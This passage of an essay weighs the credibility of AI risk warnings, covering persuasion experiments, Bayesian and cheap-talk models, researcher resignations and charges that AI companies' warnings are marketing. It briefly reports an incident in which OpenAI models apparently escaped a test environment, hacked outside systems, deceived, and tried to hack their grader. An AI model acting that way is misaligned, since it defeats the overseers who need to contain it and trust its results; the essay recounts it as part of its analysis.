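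Related research on two other questions also suggests modest effects. Horne, in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 people false information with warning labels from the social media platform, other users, fact checkers or an AI. All four labels reduced trust in the information, and the AI label reduced it slightly more than the others. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, found in eight experiments that, contrary to a common belief, speakers who shared the listener's demographic characteristics were not reliably more persuasive. A campaign may have other good reasons to recruit a nurse to warn nurses about AI, but it shouldn't rely on the resemblance to make the warning more persuasive.

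### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Campaigners have compared speakers less formally. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reaction to each part of a script as they hear it.

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, Engagious used a script telling people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked into outside systems and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident,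 and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

An example may well persuade people more than an executive's warning, because people often find events more convincing than predictions and don't have to trust the predictor's motives to believe them. Slingshot's poll on Musk's warning suggests that executives' warnings can persuade some audiences, but it doesn't show that they persuade as well as an example.

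The two rounds cannot prove that the messenger made the difference, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and the new script openly admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Either change could have made the audience more receptive. The rounds also took place on different dates, so the news may have affected them differently. Participants were not randomly assigned to a script, and the published summary omits both the number of participants and their dial scores. People in a focus group also hear one another's reactions, so one horrified participant can affect the whole room.

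A proper test would randomly assign people in one large sample to hear about the executives' warning, the incident, both or neither. Even that would compare testimony with an event, rather than one speaker with another. Participants who had never heard of Hugging Face still had to trust the script's account of what happened there. To measure a messenger effect, Engagious would have to attribute the same account of the incident to different speakers, such as Altman and an independent security researcher.

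It is also unclear how much the executives' failure in July hurt the campaign, because participants in that round supported all six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### Which warnings people respond to

The speaker may often matter less than the message, and some messages about AI do better than others. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They did the study for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for rules on AI. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw a different set of four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk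 did worse, with existential risk last.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people can't call everything important. But some message always ranks last, even if every message on the list would alarm people. The method records which messages people pick, not whether their opinions or behaviour change. Each theme also rests on only three sentences, so one low-scoring sentence can pull down the whole theme's score. Mental health scored poorly mostly because of a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality.

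Trippenbach and colleagues themselves report a further weakness in the case for mobilising people around jobs. People in their focus groups cared a great deal about work but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Another complaint about extinction warnings is that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about either extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

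Headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment belief that AI can cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. The best evidence that these headlines distract from present harms came from the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive. People thought present harms were more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had read.

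So the simple version of the complaint, that a reader who worries about extinction stops worrying about bias, looks wrong. A more careful critic could reply that the scarce resource is legislators' and editors' time. A respondent can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee cannot hold every hearing, and five headlines in an online survey are weak evidence about the effects of years of coverage. The results are also compatible with the Seismic ranking, because a warning can raise concern about extinction and still rank below a warning about jobs when people have to choose.

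Changing an opinion is easier than getting someone to act on it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy saw either a statement by a fictitious politician about automation, AI and the economy, or no statement. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced one by 4.0, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Yet the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition by about three points. Across the whole sample, 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did.

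Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI discourages people from taking part. But every statement in the experiment came from a politician, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the content from the effect of the speaker. Readers may have lost interest because the arguments made the issue look more complicated, or because the speaker was a politician. Repeating the experiment with the same three statements from an economist or a union leader would help show which explanation is right.

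## How much is a warning worth when the speaker has a stake?

A warning from someone who gains by giving it can still be worth something, though usually much less than the same warning from someone who loses by it. Its value depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. A speaker who would warn in either case gives the listener no information, even when the warning is true.

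Some warnings are harder to explain by self-interest than others. A *statement against interest* is a claim that harms the person who makes it, such as a chief executive's admission that the company's product failed a safety test. A *costly signal* is an act that a speaker would be unlikely to take without sincerely holding the belief behind it, such as giving up shares to leave a company.

### Putting a number on a motive

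Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a speaker's motive can matter. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates of any real danger.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger from AI is serious. A consultant who sells protection against it gains by warning, so she warns 90% of the time if the danger is serious and 60% of the time if it isn't. In 1,000 such cases the danger is serious in 200, and she warns in 180 of those. She also warns in 480 of the 800 harmless cases. Only 180 of her 660 warnings are right, which is 27%. As a formula:

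P(serious, given a warning) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.27

Suppose an engineer has to give up his job to warn, and does so 50% of the time if the danger is serious and 5% of the time if it isn't. In the same 1,000 cases he gives 100 justified warnings and 40 false ones, so a warning from him raises the listener's belief that the danger is serious to 71%. He keeps quiet about half of the serious dangers, but his warning is stronger evidence than the consultant's because he is ten times as likely to warn when the danger is serious as when it isn't, while the consultant is only one and a half times as likely.

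| Speaker | Warns if serious | Warns if not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant, who gains by warning | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Engineer, who pays to warn | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

The consultant's silence is more reassuring than the engineer's, because she had every reason to speak.

No one has good measurements of the two frequencies that Bayes' rule requires, either for AI executives or for engineers who resign. People who argue about Amodei's motives are in effect arguing about how often he would call for a slowdown if his researchers had found nothing wrong. They don't even agree whether such calls help or hurt his company.

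### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a claim *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a rational listener can learn from such a claim. In their model, a speaker sends a message about something the listener doesn't know, and the listener then chooses an action that affects them both. Both know how far their interests differ.

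Suppose a danger can have any value from 0 to 100, all equally likely. The listener wants precautions that match the danger exactly, and the speaker wants them 10 points stricter. If the listener took exact figures at face value, a speaker who knew the danger was 40 would report 50. The listener would learn to subtract 10, the speaker would start adding 20, and the figures would soon be worthless.

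Vague warnings can be credible when exact figures can't. Suppose the speaker says "low" for a danger below 30 and "high" for one above it. The listener sets precautions at the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A speaker who sees a danger of 20 wants precautions of 30, so she prefers to tell the truth and say "low", because "high" would bring far more precautions than even she wants. The boundary falls at 30 because a speaker who sees that danger wants precautions of 40, which is 25 points from either response.

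If the speaker wanted precautions only five points stricter, three words could still carry information, with boundaries near 13 and 47. If she wanted them 25 points stricter or more, the listener could learn nothing from her message. Crawford and Sobel proved that communication in such situations always takes this form, with the speaker revealing only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the listener also learns more as the two sides' interests get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, without changing the theorem.

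If an executive with a moderate stake puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, a listener should treat the figure as meaning little more than "high".

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports experiments in which speakers shared less information the further their interests diverged from the listeners', as game theory predicts, but consistently revealed more of the truth than predicted. Chung and Harbaugh tested a situation like a shop, where an expert recommends one of two products, profits from either, and gets nothing if the customer walks away. When customers knew that the expert earned more on one product, they gave a recommendation for it less weight, though still some, and were more likely to buy nothing.

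AI companies can also offer something better than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with another tradition in economics, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie because others can verify what they disclose. A company that publishes the full logs of a safety test is closer to those speakers. The listener then worries about the tests that the company ran but didn't publish.

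### Unexpected advice

Advice that goes against the adviser's bias can be more useful than the same advice from someone neutral. Calvert (1985) showed this in *The value of biased information* for decision makers who have to rely on imperfect advisers.

Say a minister will block a new AI model only if she thinks the chance that it is dangerous is above 50%, and she starts at 20%. Her neutral adviser objects to 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. His objection raises her estimate to 47%, so she lets the model through. She would also have let it through if he had approved it, so his advice can't change her decision. Her other adviser is an enthusiast who objects to only 30% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. His objection raises her estimate from 20% to 79%, and she blocks the model. His approval lowers it only to 15%.

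Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected objection from a biased adviser can alert a leader to harm in a way that a neutral adviser's can't. Calvert also concluded that, under certain reasonable conditions, a rational person should seek out sources that lean the same way they do, even if those sources are no easier to consult. An investor who is keen on AI could use this to defend reading mostly other enthusiasts, but only if he would change his mind when they expressed doubts.

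Ordinary listeners seem to reason similarly. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had people read arguments for stronger or weaker law enforcement from either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker enforcement, which would have benefited him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger enforcement. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8* presents this as a lesson about integrity, although surprise may also have made people read the criminal's argument more carefully. The criminal also started with little credibility, so a respected scientist who argues against their own interests may gain much less.

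Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) separated two suspicions listeners might have about a speaker. They had people read a politician's speech that took the environmental side in a dispute over a company's pollution of a river, and varied what readers knew about his background and audience. Readers who knew he was addressing environmentalists could suspect *reporting bias*, meaning that he was saying what suited the occasion. If they knew he had long been an environmentalist, they could suspect *knowledge bias*, meaning that he was honest but had a lopsided view of the facts. Readers found the speech more persuasive and the speaker less biased when the speech went against what his background or audience would have led them to expect.

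When someone who leaves an AI company gives up money to speak, that is good evidence that they believe what they say, which counts against reporting bias, but it is little evidence against knowledge bias. An engineer who has spent years among colleagues who expect a catastrophe may sincerely report a belief he absorbed from them.

Changing one's mind can also count against a speaker. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) describe a dilemma in which people distrust experts as biased if their advice never changes and as ill-informed if it does. An AI researcher who has warned of disaster for twenty years therefore looks like a zealot to some listeners, while one who started last year seems not to have understood the subject before. In the paper's experiments, the problem was worse than the model had predicted, and it appeared even when listeners had no information of their own to compare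 with the advice. People followed advice much more readily when it came from an algorithm.

### Fines, checks and effort

Listeners rarely share all of a speaker's interests, and they cannot rely on AI executives to say something surprising. *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), by the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, examines what can substitute for shared interests. Lupia's lecture slides, *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), set out the argument.

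In the basic model, a listener has to choose between two options, and a speaker, who may lie, tells her that one is better or worse than the other. She is unsure which option is better, whether the speaker shares her interests, and whether he knows the answer. She will act on what he says only if she thinks it more likely than not that he shares her interests and thinks there is at least some chance he knows the answer. Both conditions depend on what she believes about him. If she is wrong, she will confidently follow bad advice, so the fact that he persuaded her doesn't show that she decided well.

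Penalties for lying and outside verification can make a speaker credible even when its interests differ from the listener's. Suppose, again for illustration, that a false assurance of safety would earn a company $100 million and regulators catch only one such lie in ten. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make lying unprofitable on average. The model represents verification as a chance that the listener hears the truth whatever the speaker says. An outside evaluator with access to a company's systems does roughly this, as long as the company can't control what the evaluator publishes.

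The third force is costly effort. A person who pays to speak must care about the outcome, but their interests may be opposed to the listener's. When California voters faced five competing ballot measures on insurance reform, the campaigns spent over $80 million. Voters couldn't infer from the spending that a campaign was honest, because its backers hoped to recoup the money. Giving up shares is better evidence of honesty than campaign spending, provided the person doesn't expect a comparable reward elsewhere.

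In Lupia's exit poll of those same voters, people who knew few details of the measures but knew who had endorsed them voted much like well-informed people. Knowing who stood to gain from each measure largely made up for not knowing its details.

Lupia and McCubbins tested the model by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser said "heads" or "tails", and hidden die rolls determined whether he knew the result and whether he earned money when the predictor was right or when the predictor was wrong. When the penalty for lying was large enough, or the advice was likely enough to be checked, people followed it and did well, as the model predicted.

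They also ran a telephone survey of 1,464 people. Some heard that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on prisons, while a fifth heard about no host. The host had the most influence on people who usually agreed with him on politics and thought he knew the subject. Lupia concludes that perceived knowledge and trust are fundamental, and that shared ideology matters because it affects those two perceptions. But if respondents rated the host after giving their opinion on prisons, as the order of the questions in the slides suggests, some may have found him knowledgeable because they already agreed with him.

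Competition between speakers helps too. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins ran an experiment in which rival experts advised jurors. Game theory predicted that the rivalry would produce nothing useful, but the experts told the truth often enough for jurors to make better decisions. The jurors improved more when the experimenters added penalties for lying or the threat that statements would be checked. Many rival experts take part in the public argument about AI, but they face very few penalties for lying.

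### What four departures cost

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, left Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company, and added that Google had acted responsibly. He gave up little by leaving, since he was 75 and had a long career behind him. His warning went further against his own interests, because it cast doubt on the value of his life's work, which he said a part of him regretted. His praise for Google also makes spite an unlikely motive. None of this shows that his forecasts are right, and some of his earlier ones had failed.

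Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he understood that he would lose his shares. By his account, they made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After reporters revealed the terms, OpenAI said that it would not take back former employees' vested shares, so he kept his. His refusal is still nearly as strong evidence of his sincerity, because he seems to have expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he decided. It showed that he valued the freedom to criticise OpenAI more than the money, but not that any particular forecast was right.

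Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is harder to assess. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he quit two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and that he told her he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the 27-year-old was leaving the industry altogether, so he was also giving up a well-paid career, at least for now.

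Coxon, however, still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). His shares would lose value if his warning led governments to halt AI development, but they could gain value if it convinced investors of AI's power. His posts also reached more than 100 million people and made him famous overnight. Fame can bring book contracts and jobs in campaigning, although he could hardly have counted on that much attention when he posted.

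Coxon had been at Anthropic only four months. The "3 years of working at the lab" in Fortune's headline include his time at OpenAI. Four months is a short time to learn how a company behaves under pressure, and someone who leaves a job that soon may simply have disliked it. His short tenure most weakens his claim that neither company is acting responsibly, which is better supported for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Coxon himself told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He was concerned that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. His admission weakens his case, which is a reason to think he is honest, but it also means his warning about Anthropic is mostly a prediction.

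The objection is much weaker against his other main claim, that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Four months of lunches would be enough to learn that. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, confirmed it the next day. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

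Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is a statement against interest because it embarrasses his employer. The 10% figure may not be, since some sceptics, according to Fortune, think that talk of such dangers makes the companies' products seem all-powerful. But the admission seems unlikely to have harmed Hubinger much personally, and if Anthropic tolerates such candour from its staff, the embarrassment to the company adds fairly little to his credibility. His agreement with Coxon also adds less than a second opinion normally would, because they worked at the same company and may have formed their views from the same evidence and conversations.

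OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. The company first said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 8 October the researchers replied with an open letter to the company's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, in which they denied mishandling anything, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

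ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company had told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

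Both sides have a stake in being believed. The researchers need to protect their reputations if they want to work in the field again, and OpenAI needs to show that its outside checks are real. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety. The messages to METR and the findings of OpenAI's investigation would be better evidence than either side's statements, and without them an outsider has little reason to be confident either way.

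The three did not choose to lose their jobs, so their dismissals are not the kind of costly signal that Kokotajlo's refusal was. Their larger effect may be on what listeners can infer from everyone else at OpenAI. In their letter, the researchers say they fear that the company's handling of the affair has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Suppose that fear of dismissal makes the engineer in the earlier example five times less likely to speak, so that he warns 10% of the time if the danger is serious and 1% if it isn't. A warning from him would still raise belief that the danger is serious from 20% to 71%, but his silence would lower it only to 19%, instead of 12% as before. If a company frightens its staff, their silence therefore gives the public little reassurance.

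### Sincere people can be wrong

A sacrifice shows at most that a speaker means what they say. People have given up savings and careers for beliefs that turned out to be false. To conclude that a warning is likely to be true, a listener also needs some reason to think that the speaker would not believe it if it were false. The example assumes such a reason by giving the engineer only a 5% chance of resigning over nothing. If worry among the people around him increased that chance to 25%, his warning would raise belief to only 33%.

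Departures are also hard to interpret because the news covers researchers who leave in alarm and not those who stay. Suppose AI companies employ 3,000 researchers, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaving in alarm over nothing. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so at least one such departure is about 95% likely even if there is no danger.

The engineer's warning raised the listener's belief in a serious danger to 71% because she was already watching him in particular. If she learns only that someone in the industry has resigned in alarm, she has learned something that was 95% likely anyway. Even if a serious danger would make such a resignation certain, her belief should rise only from 20% to 21%.

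It would be wrong to dismiss Coxon on this basis alone, because listeners also know what he said, what he had access to and that a senior colleague agreed with him. But the number of departures is better evidence than any single one. If each of 3,000 people has a 0.1% chance of leaving over nothing, about three would do so on average, and eight or more would do so only about 1% of the time. The 1% figure assumes that they decide independently, but people who leave AI companies read one another's posts, and after one resignation reaches 100 million people, the next few are partly a response to it.

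## Are AI companies' promises and warnings a form of marketing?

The promises are a form of marketing, and few people would deny it. The warnings are harder to classify, because a warning can be sincere and true and still help the company that gives it. The *marketing charge* is that AI companies warn of danger to sell their products, distract the public from other harms or gain favourable rules. Some warnings probably do help the companies in these ways, but there is good evidence that several of the leaders who give them believed in the danger before they had an AI company to promote.

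### How a forecast raises money

A company that wants to build something expensive has to raise money before it can show the product, so it offers investors a forecast. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente, in *Promising Technology* (1993), described how such forecasts tend to become requirements. Investors who believe the forecast fund the work, and engineers who believe it take the jobs. The investors then expect what they paid for, and managers have to organise the work around delivering it. Competitors who doubt the forecast may have to pursue it too, in case it is right.

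Van Lente and Arie Rip later applied this to Moore's law, the 1965 forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers planned their products around the forecast, and it held for decades partly because so many firms worked to meet it. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), a review by Mads Borup, Nik Brown and colleagues, also discusses the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's observation that the people who build a technology are often less sure of it than the managers and investors one step away, who see the results without the difficulties.

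Anthropic has made large promises and raised a great deal of money. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Before its share offering, the company was boasting of a $30 trillion market, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* It then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5 trillion, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports. If investors eventually pay no more than 25 times annual profit, Anthropic will need to earn $60 billion a year to support that valuation. In September, it had just had its second profitable quarter in a row. Its new shareholders will expect a great deal of growth, but Amodei has also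 promised to slow down.

A company can hype without lying. An investor who backs ten speculative firms expects to lose money on most of them and needs one to become huge, so a founder who forecasts a modest success has little to offer. He will lose funding and recruits to a bolder founder, even if both are sincere. If the bold forecast fails, nobody can be sure until years later, when the company has already spent the money.

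AI companies make more modest promises to consumers than to investors. Serazio (2026) studied more than seventy AI commercials for *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. Advertisers encourage viewers to let AI organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or handle a eulogy. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks the commercials have to make an artificial and unpopular product feel authentic enough for such personal tasks.

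### What a warning could buy

Serazio argues that talk of extinction is part of the same sales effort, whether or not the speakers intend it. He reasons that companies that want to be the most valuable in history need to sell the most powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He was writing in October, when both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares. Coxon insists that the warnings are no "marketing stunt", but Serazio replies that a statement can be both alarmist and advertising.

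Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had already named a related habit *criti-hype*: accepting a company's claims about how powerful its product is, but predicting terrible results instead of wonderful ones. He was mainly criticizing academics, journalists and film-makers, who thought they were attacking the companies but were spreading their claims for free. Warnings about a product can therefore advertise its power even if no company planned it. Vice later applied the term to talk of AI doom.

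The commercials Serazio cites are evidence against his argument that the warnings are marketing. If danger sold AI to the public, advertisers would presumably use it, and these commercials feature book clubs instead. He could answer that the warnings are meant for investors, but some of the people with the most to gain from investors' excitement play down the danger. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sold the chips behind the AI boom, dismissed the panic. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

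Warnings about AI's dangers can also help a company market itself as careful, and there is better evidence for this. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that AI's enormous risk and potential are together Anthropic's "main selling point", and that the company courts business customers by stressing how safety-minded it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes something similar in recruitment. He writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Those companies then take an interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and it works only if a reputation for safety helps a company make money or attract staff.

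The second accusation is that talk of distant danger distracts from present harm. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made it in March 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. They thought the letter's talk of powerful future minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the public with synthetic media. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel makes a similar complaint about academics who publicly decry the harms of technology but then choose to study the latest hyped invention, which hardly anyone uses yet.

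In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which counts against the claim that such warnings distract people from those harms. The claim does not fit what Amodei writes either. If he wanted to distract people from corporate power, he would not have listed AI companies themselves as a tier of risk in his January 2026 essay. He wrote that they control the data centres and could influence the millions of people who use their products every day, and he admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to say, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports.

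In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) makes the narrower and more convincing complaint that the company's prospectus covers the risks to investors at length but contains little about the risks to everyone else. The prospectus, which a company must publish before it first sells shares, does discuss the land, water and electricity that data centres use, but only as a cause of public opposition and new charges that could hurt the business. Under American securities law, a prospectus is meant to inform investors about risks to them, so this focus is weak evidence of a plan to distract. Still, readers who look to it for an account of AI's harms will get a lopsided one.

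The most influential accusation in Washington is that AI companies' warnings are a means of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Rules can favour large companies because the cost of complying takes up less of their revenue. For example, a compulsory safety audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 billion, but half the revenue of one with sales of $40 million.

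This accusation could be true even if everyone involved is sincere. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on alcohol sales because they believed in them, and bootleggers profited from the bans. Andreessen cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers, though an executive could easily be both. Andreessen and Sacks also have a financial interest, since both invest in start-ups that might have to pay for the audits.

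How much a law burdens small companies also depends on whom it covers. California's 2025 AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million, so a start-up with sales of $40 million is exempt from them. Sacks's charge is therefore weak against that law and stronger against any rule without such a threshold.

Sacks thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation, but Karpf thinks it wants too little, and of the wrong kind. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that he supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as making every company adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. Karpf prefers a suggestion from Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could hold the industry liable for the harm its products cause. Whether a company supports liability for itself is a better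 test of regulatory capture than whether it supports regulation in general.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Much of the recent argument about motives is about *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei published on 12 September 2026. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. He thinks this process could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

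Amodei's other reason is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents acted as a swarm and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

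He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act for themselves. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn plenty from current models. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if they gained a year or two before AI reached the critical level of capability and spent that time on alignment.

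The plan has three steps, none of which involves a halt to training. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk answered "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down.

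Amodei writes in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which helps the critics' case. He is probably right, because if every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei wrote. A chief executive who feared a catastrophe would want such an agreement, but one who feared only his competitors might want it too, so the call alone is weak evidence of Amodei's sincerity.

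Steps that Anthropic takes alone are better evidence, because competitors can keep working during any delay. On 30 November Amodei published the second essay, with five principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the 14 days are far fewer than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. He also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% that morning, to $98.85.

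At that price the rise was worth roughly $130 billion on paper, so investors did not treat the delay as much of a sacrifice. But one morning's trading is weak evidence. The shares had fallen below $83 the week before and may have been recovering anyway, and investors may have been relieved that the speed limit was so mild. To find out whether warnings raise share prices, a researcher would have to collect many warnings and compare how the company's shares moved on the day of each one with how similar companies' shares moved.

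### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the whole marketing charge "clearly false". He gives three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

He cites a 2024 survey of researchers, most of them academics, as evidence of what outsiders think, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several former AI company employees. He overstates the case a little. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years. He also claims that company staff are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm, which a survey of academics and a list of names can't establish. Outsiders are also not wholly independent, since they get much of their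 information about new models from the companies.

Even so, professors who have no AI shares to sell give much the same warning as the executives, which is a serious problem for the claim that the companies invented the danger. Their agreement does not affect Serazio's argument, because a company can profit from a worry it did not create.

Alexander's best evidence is about the leaders' past. Amodei took part in a debate about the risk from superintelligence, with a 62-page transcript, in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, could not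 see how the coalition would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how it would raise more money.

So Amodei was promoting something like the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* nine years before Anthropic sold shares, and at least one executive thought it was bad for business. Altman and Musk also gave early warnings. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Musk had been giving similar warnings since 2014.

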